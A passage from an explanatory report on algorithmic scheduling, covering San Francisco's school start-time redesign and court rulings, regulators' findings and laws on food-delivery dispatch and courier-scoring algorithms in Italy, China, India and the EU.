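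By April 2021 the San Francisco Unified School District had chosen three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The schedule saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses and gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same closing time, so their teachers could train together. The district also said the times would be more consistent from school to school.

The three researchers report that the project updated the schedules of all 133 schools, but according to the news site Audacy, start times stayed the same at 48 schools and moved by less than ten minutes at nine others. The law and the choice of three slots also decided much of the outcome. Neither high schools nor middle schools could legally open at 7:50, the earliest slot, so it was left for elementary schools. San Francisco thus asked some of its youngest students to start first, as Boston had, but 35 minutes later than Boston's earliest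 time.

### What San Francisco's families reported

The district surveyed elementary and K-8 families and staff in spring 2022, during the first year of the new times. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 people approved of the changes. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* gives the number surveyed as about 27,000 parents and staff, but Shrey Patel's student poster *Surprise?* (2023) analyses 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. The larger figures may count everyone who received the survey, or the poster may cover only some of the responses.

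Survey respondents in the poster rated the new times 3.26 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. Satisfaction depended heavily on the time a family had received.

| Group | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Received their first choice of the three times | 4.09 |
| Received their second choice | 2.73 |
| Received their third choice | 1.84 |
| Asian families | 3.41 |
| White families | 3.24 |
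| African American families | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native families | 2.90 |

If the same people answered both questions, these averages imply that between 39 and 63 percent of them got their first choice, so at least 37 percent got a time they liked less. An average just above neutral is also consistent with many families being satisfied and many unhappy. African American families were slightly dissatisfied on average, which a report of majority approval leaves out.

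Response rates ranged from under 10 percent at some schools to almost 50 percent at others. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, and the average hardly moved. Reweighting corrects for groups that answered less often, but within each group, the people who answered may have felt differently from those who did not. Satisfaction also fell by 0.031 points for every minute that a school moved later, or about 1.5 points for a move from one slot to the next. This estimate is fragile because all the families at a school had the same change, which makes its effect hard to separate from everything else about the school.

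The survey came after the decision and left out high-school families, whose children the law was meant to help. SFUSD (2022) presented it as a way to gather feedback and decide whether start times might need to change from 2024 on. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) lists parents and principals among those who explored schedules with the interactive tools, but the researchers' abstract and the INFORMS release mention only policymakers and district leaders. If the release is right, San Francisco gave its officials much better means of choosing a schedule than Boston had, but most parents only received a questionnaire after the decision.

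### Boston and San Francisco compared

*Let's Have a Conversation* treats the two cities like an experiment, in which Boston got a finished schedule and failed while San Francisco got a tool and succeeded. But the cities differed in many other respects.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | The district's own policy | A state law with a deadline |
| Situation of the students | In school as usual | Returning from a year online |
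| Schools with a changed start time | 84% | About 64% |
| Earliest start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Time between announcement and start | About nine months | About four months |
| Who explored the alternatives | Mostly the researchers | Officials, with a spreadsheet |

Any of the first four differences could explain why San Francisco's families protested less. Delarue mentions the legal pressure and the chance to start with a clean slate. After a year at home, many families had no morning routine left to disrupt. Boston's families had more time to prepare than San Francisco's, so short notice alone can't explain Boston's protests.

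With one city of each kind, nobody can separate these causes. A single case is better for showing what can happen. Boston's bus routes show that a district can run 50 fewer buses without lengthening the average ride, and its start times show that a plan with an explicit equity goal can fail for lack of consent. New York's closures show that a measure of equal service can favour cutting the busiest stations. These cases don't show how often such things happen, and known cases are an unusual sample. A district that tried similar software and quietly dropped it would have had little reason to publish, and the detailed accounts of San Francisco's success come largely from the people who built its tools.

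The researchers could still easily rerun the 2017 Boston model with a penalty for changing start times. For each weight on the penalty, they could record how many schools would change times, how many buses the district would need and how the good times would be distributed among racial groups. Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity, since the old times favoured richer neighbourhoods. The results would show how much less, and whether a schedule that changed the times of half as many schools could have kept most of the gain in equity.

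## Court rulings, regulators' findings and new laws on dispatch algorithms

Couriers who work through an app usually cannot read the rule that ranks them or assigns orders, unlike the Boston parents, who could read the goals behind the timetable they rejected. Most of what outsiders know about such rules comes from judges and inspectors, who can demand documents and examine the software. Italy has produced unusually detailed records on two delivery companies, Deliveroo and Glovo. In China, a magazine revealed much of the same kind of information. Governments in China, India and the European Union have since put pressure on companies or passed laws.

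### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts at the start of the week. The app opened for booking at 11:00 for some riders, 15:00 for others and 17:00 for the rest. *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo* (Fava, 2021) describes the two indices that determined when a rider could book, one for reliability and one for working at peak times. A rider's reliability index fell if they failed to cancel a booked shift at least 24 hours ahead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court rules Deliveroo used discriminatory algorithm*.

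Suppose 30 riders want a Saturday evening shift with 20 places, and they book in three groups of ten, the last at 17:00. The first two groups fill the shift, leaving no places for the third. The riders in the third group then miss the peak work that would have raised their other index, so their low rank can easily last for weeks.

Three unions sued in December 2019. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* summarises their argument that the score penalised riders who missed work for lawful reasons, such as a strike, a disability or a sick child. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court ruled for the unions and found *indirect discrimination*. Under Italian law, a rule is indirectly discriminatory if it looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic, such as a disability or a religion, at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim makes the rule necessary.

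Deliveroo's index deducted the same points from a rider who overslept as from one who was on strike or in hospital. Riders then got less work because they had been ill or had used their legal right to strike. Fassina quotes the judge's remark that the platform can take off its blindfold "when it wants". Deliveroo already excused absences in a couple of cases, such as a technical fault in the app, so it could have excused others.

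The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm and publicise the decision, according to IOE's *Italy*. Deliveroo had dropped the booking system two months earlier, so the order probably had little effect on its riders' working week.

A company can reasonably count every absence, whatever the reason, when it forecasts how many riders will turn up, because any absence can delay a customer's order. But the index also determined who could work the following week, and a strike in one week is weak evidence that a rider will miss a shift in the next.

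Most fairness measures in routing research assume anonymity, so they also ignore workers' individual circumstances. The Bologna judge in effect rejected that assumption. However, a platform that wants to excuse absences for illness or strikes has to ask about them, and then holds sensitive information that data protection law restricts. It could instead let every rider miss a few shifts a month without giving a reason. That would make staffing a little less predictable but would require no medical notes.

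### Foodinho's score and its weights

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, examined the scoring calculations in more detail. Its inspectors visited Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, in July 2019, and the finance police inspected the company for the authority in 2022 and 2023. Foodinho gives each courier an "excellence score", and couriers with high scores can book shifts before the others. The weights in the table come from the Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) and *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

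| Part of the score | Inspection of 2019 | Florence, inspection of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Shops' and restaurants' ratings | 5% | – |
| Productivity | 35% | – |
| Booked shifts missed | – | 5% |

Foodinho chose these weights, and by 2023 they differed from city to city, so a customer's thumbs-down could lower a courier's score more in one city than in another. In 2019 the company kept some places in each shift open to everyone, whatever their score, to avoid penalising newcomers too much.

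By 2023 the software also rescaled each part of the score to the local fleet, giving the lowest courier in the city 0, the highest 5 and the others something in between. For example, if customers' ratings in Florence run from 4.6 to 5 and the number of orders runs from 20 to 220, a courier rated 4.8 gets 2.5 for her rating and loses 0.33 · 2.5 = 0.825 points against the best-rated courier. One more delivery adds 0.45 · 5/200 = 0.01125 points, so she needs about 73 more deliveries to make up for the 0.2 gap in her rating. If a courier rated 4.0 then joins the fleet, the first courier needs only about 29 to make up the same gap, although nothing about her work has changed. (The example ignores the extra weight that the score gave to recent days.) In 2024 Foodinho told the authority that it intended to stop rescaling the scores.

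The files contain much less about who gets which order. In 2019 Foodinho said that the software, which its parent company develops, tends to send the courier nearest to the pickup. It later listed five inputs: the courier's vehicle and position, the distance to the pickup, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery. The list gives no weights or objective, and it leaves out the courier's earnings so far and time spent waiting. The fair dispatch rules that Sühr and colleagues tested on taxi records would need at least the earnings.

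One price that does appear is the 5 cents a minute (€3 an hour) that Foodinho paid couriers in 2019 for waiting at a restaurant. The first 10 to 15 minutes were unpaid, so a kitchen delay within that period cost neither the restaurant nor the platform anything in waiting pay.

In July 2023 the inspectors found a separate "rating" of 4.5 attached to every Italian courier. Foodinho's staff could not explain it at first, then identified it as a leftover from an older version of the app. The company deleted it in January 2024.

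### Two fines and the company's defences

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* gives reasons including that Foodinho had not told couriers about the automated scoring and had given them no proper way to contest it. A Milan court annulled the decision in 2022, Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in 2023, and the fine became final when Foodinho did not take the case further. JD Supra reported that the authority also ordered Deliveroo to check periodically whether its algorithms gave correct results.

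The second inquiry began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. Staff deactivated his account so that nobody else could use it. The software required staff to pick a reason from a list that did not include death, so they picked "other". The system automatically sent him a message about the deactivation. Foodinho called the message a human error.

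Foodinho mainly argued that couriers are free to decide whether and when to work, and that few shifts were ever full. Its defence of the penalty for missed shifts weakened this argument. It said the penalty protects other couriers who would have liked the place, but a missed booking harms them only if places are scarce. The authority also found full shifts every day in Rome and Milan.

Foodinho also argued that staff supervised the system. Its experts had counted 198 manual changes in one week across Italy, which the authority thought far too few for a company with tens of thousands of couriers. Their evidence on deactivated accounts was more seriously flawed, because they had searched only for records carrying a staff member's email address and so could not have found an account that the software had closed by itself. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and temporarily blocked accounts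 53,861 times.

The dispute over refused orders involved customers' interests more directly. Foodinho said that handing back an order never affected a courier's chances of work. But the records listed "reassignments" as a reason for closing accounts, and training slides told staff that couriers who handed back every order in a shift lost their guaranteed place. The company replied that this protected customers and the service, which is plausible because a courier who refuses every order takes up a place without delivering anything. Italian law, however, forbids platforms to reduce a courier's work for declining a job. Lawmakers thus made protecting couriers who refuse orders a constraint, whereas Foodinho had treated it as one factor to weigh against others.

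In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, up from €2.6 million in its first decision, and banned the company from using facial recognition to check couriers' identity. It also required Foodinho to let people contest automated decisions, to test its algorithms regularly and to guard against biased customer ratings. It did not say what weights the algorithms should use. The authority found that Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled couriers' data since the first decision, which suggests that the first fine was too small to deter it.

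### The Palermo judgment

Unions challenged Foodinho's courier score in court. On 17 November 2023 the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) held that rewarding couriers for the number of deliveries they made and for working in high-demand hours discriminated indirectly against those who can do less because of age, disability or family duties. High-demand hours were usually dinnertime on Saturday and Sunday, and the judge held that rewarding work in these hours also disadvantaged observant Jews, who do not work on the Sabbath. He also ruled against the criterion on missed shifts. The complaint about facial recognition failed (De Petris, 2024).

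Foodinho does not know its couriers' personal circumstances, and the judge saw this as the problem. He reasoned that a company may not rank people against one another for work while deliberately disregarding the differences among them. The score covers the last 28 days on which a courier used the app, so a month in hospital has little effect on it. But a parent who can ride for only two hours an evening collects fewer deliveries on each of those days.

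Foodinho argued only that the score protected the couriers themselves, so the judge did not weigh any business need for it. People order more food at weekends, and a platform may need to reward weekend work to have enough couriers. A court could accept that as a legitimate aim and ask whether the score was necessary to achieve it. Another platform that made this argument might win on the same facts.

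The unions alleged potential harm without naming any courier who had lost work, which the law allows when an employer's conduct affects people collectively. The judgment therefore does not estimate how many couriers lost shifts or how much they lost, or establish whether parents and older couriers really had lower scores. The booking records could have shown some of this, but the judge did not need it to decide the case.

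Legal files have other limits. They describe a formula as it stood on the day of an inspection, and Foodinho's weights had changed by the next one. Inspectors follow complaints and news stories, so fines against two companies are weak evidence of how often others use similar scores. Much of the description comes from a company defending itself. Courts decide whether a rule is lawful, not whether a 17 percent weight on weekend dinners would be better at 10 or 25 percent.

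### China's shrinking delivery times

Meituan and Ele.me controlled almost 98 percent of Chinese food delivery, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022). Their software assigned orders and set delivery deadlines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published six months' research, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. It reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms, food giants' delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020) summarised the magazine's findings that couriers sped and broke traffic rules to avoid penalties, and that accidents regularly killed or injured them and other people.

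The times could shrink without anyone deciding to shorten them.

1. The software sets the limit for a trip from the time that similar trips took before.
2. A courier who misses the limit loses money, so she tries to finish with some minutes to spare in case the kitchen is slow or the lift is out of order.
3. To gain those minutes she rides faster, sometimes against the traffic or through a red light.
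4. The app records a shorter trip but not how she managed it.
5. The software takes the shorter trips as evidence that the journey needs less time, and lowers the limit.

An example with invented numbers shows what drives the loop. Suppose the limit is last month's average time plus four minutes, and couriers aim to finish six minutes early. If the average is 34 minutes, the limit is 38 and couriers aim for 32. The next month's limit is 36, and they aim for 30. The limit keeps falling by two minutes a month, because couriers want six spare minutes and the formula gives them four, until nobody can ride any faster. A courier gains by hurrying if the others do not, but when they all hurry, they take more risk and the deadline is no easier to meet.

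Meituan apologised and promised eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and more time in bad weather. If it adds the eight minutes to its formula permanently, couriers get twelve spare minutes instead of the six they want, and the limit stops falling, but if it only adds them once to the current limits, the gain disappears after four months. Ele.me let customers volunteer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which made couriers' safety depend on customers' goodwill. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me also promised not to punish couriers with good records for late deliveries.

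In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidance telling food delivery platforms not to judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm" but to "take the middle" when setting order numbers and punctuality targets, and to relax delivery times. This rules out setting everyone's deadline from one reckless courier's record. It may not stop deadlines from tightening, because a limit based on average delivery time still falls when all couriers speed up. A limit calculated from the distance and a lawful speed would not change with how fast couriers ride.

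China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and penalties. The rules do not specify a reasonable delivery time. In November 2024 the country's internet regulator began a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms, including their use to set overly short delivery times.

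The platforms have since moved away from fines. Meituan has tried replacing them with a points system in more than 70 cities, and JD.com, a newer competitor in food delivery, announced a similar trial in 25, according to City News Service. Points relieve the pressure only if they affect couriers' income less than the fines did. Wang Haisu, a Shanghai traffic officer, told the same outlet that police had traced red-light running to the algorithm's effect on delivery times and pay. Riders' violations and accidents there have fallen since a new algorithm was introduced, but stricter policing could have contributed, and nobody compared Shanghai with a similar city that kept the old algorithm.

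### Ten-minute delivery in India

In India the dispute was over a deadline that the companies advertised. Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy's Instamart, which deliver groceries from small local warehouses, promised for years to deliver in about ten minutes. Unlike the Chinese limits, this deadline did not shrink automatically, but it was very short from the start. Couriers' unions called strikes on 25 and 31 December 2025 to demand an end to the promise. In January 2026 the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, urged the companies to drop it, and Blinkit removed it from its branding.

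The companies argued that short distances, not fast riding, made the speed possible. Deepinder Goyal, who then headed Blinkit's parent company, said that staff pack an order in about two and a half minutes and that a courier then covers less than two kilometres in about eight. That is an average of about 15 kilometres an hour, slower than many cyclists ride. He added that the courier's app does not show the time promised to the customer.

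The argument holds for averages. But if packing takes five minutes instead of two and a half, a courier has to cover the two kilometres at 24 kilometres an hour to keep the promise. Couriers paid by the order also have a reason to hurry even without a countdown. Removing a slogan changes neither of these pressures, though it may make customers more patient. Customers had shown by ordering that they wanted the speed, and the dispute was partly about whether their demand justified it when couriers and other road users bore the risk.

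### What the European directive makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers the algorithms that manage the roughly 43 million people in the Union who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. By 1 December only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

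Platforms must tell workers which decisions the systems make or support, and the main parameters they use and their relative importance. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review. At least every two years, platforms must assess with workers' representatives how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it. For couriers who are legally employees, platforms must also assess the risk of accidents and may not use the systems to put undue pressure on them, which seems to cover a loop like the Chinese one.

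The duty to disclose would cover the four criteria in Foodinho's score and their percentages, which inspectors had to uncover. It is less clear that the duty would cover the objective. A company could list the courier's position and vehicle as the main parameters of its dispatch system and never state that the system minimizes customers' waiting time. It could also omit that the system gives couriers' unpaid time no weight, because a factor left out of the formula is not a parameter. The two-yearly review is more promising because it starts from the results and does not depend on the company's description of the formula.

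Italy's experience with an earlier law suggests that requiring companies to notify workers has limits. Since August 2022, Italian companies have had to explain the logic of automated systems to workers before they start work. Foodinho took on 7,405 couriers in the following months without doing so. It later stated in a notice that the score posed no risk of discrimination because it did not consider sex, age or religion, even indirectly. Garante Privacy rejected this claim because customers' ratings can reflect prejudice, and counting deliveries can disadvantage older or sick couriers.

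Platforms also invoke trade secrets. In an earlier case against Foodinho, a Palermo court ordered the company to give unions information about its systems but exempted the parts covered by commercial secrecy. Companies can reasonably worry about rivals copying a routing method that took years to build, but that concern is much weaker for the four percentages used to score couriers. Companies may also fear that couriers will game a published score. Foodinho did have cheats, who used bots to book several shifts in under a second, but they didn't need to know the weights to do it. A courier who learns that deliveries count for 45 percent will presumably try to make more deliveries, as the company intended.

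Authorities can act against platforms before the directive takes effect. A Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems, Simet and Bacciarelli report, and a Milan court placed the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision the same year over labour exploitation. Neither measure concerned what the dispatch algorithms optimize.

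Outside testing might show what the software gives weight to without exposing any code. Privacy International and eleven other organisations asked for such testing in *Time to deliver answers*, an open letter sent to Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo in January 2025. A tester could run the software twice on the same evening's orders, changing only how long one courier had gone without work. If she got no more orders after two idle hours than after ten minutes, the software would be giving her waiting time no weight.
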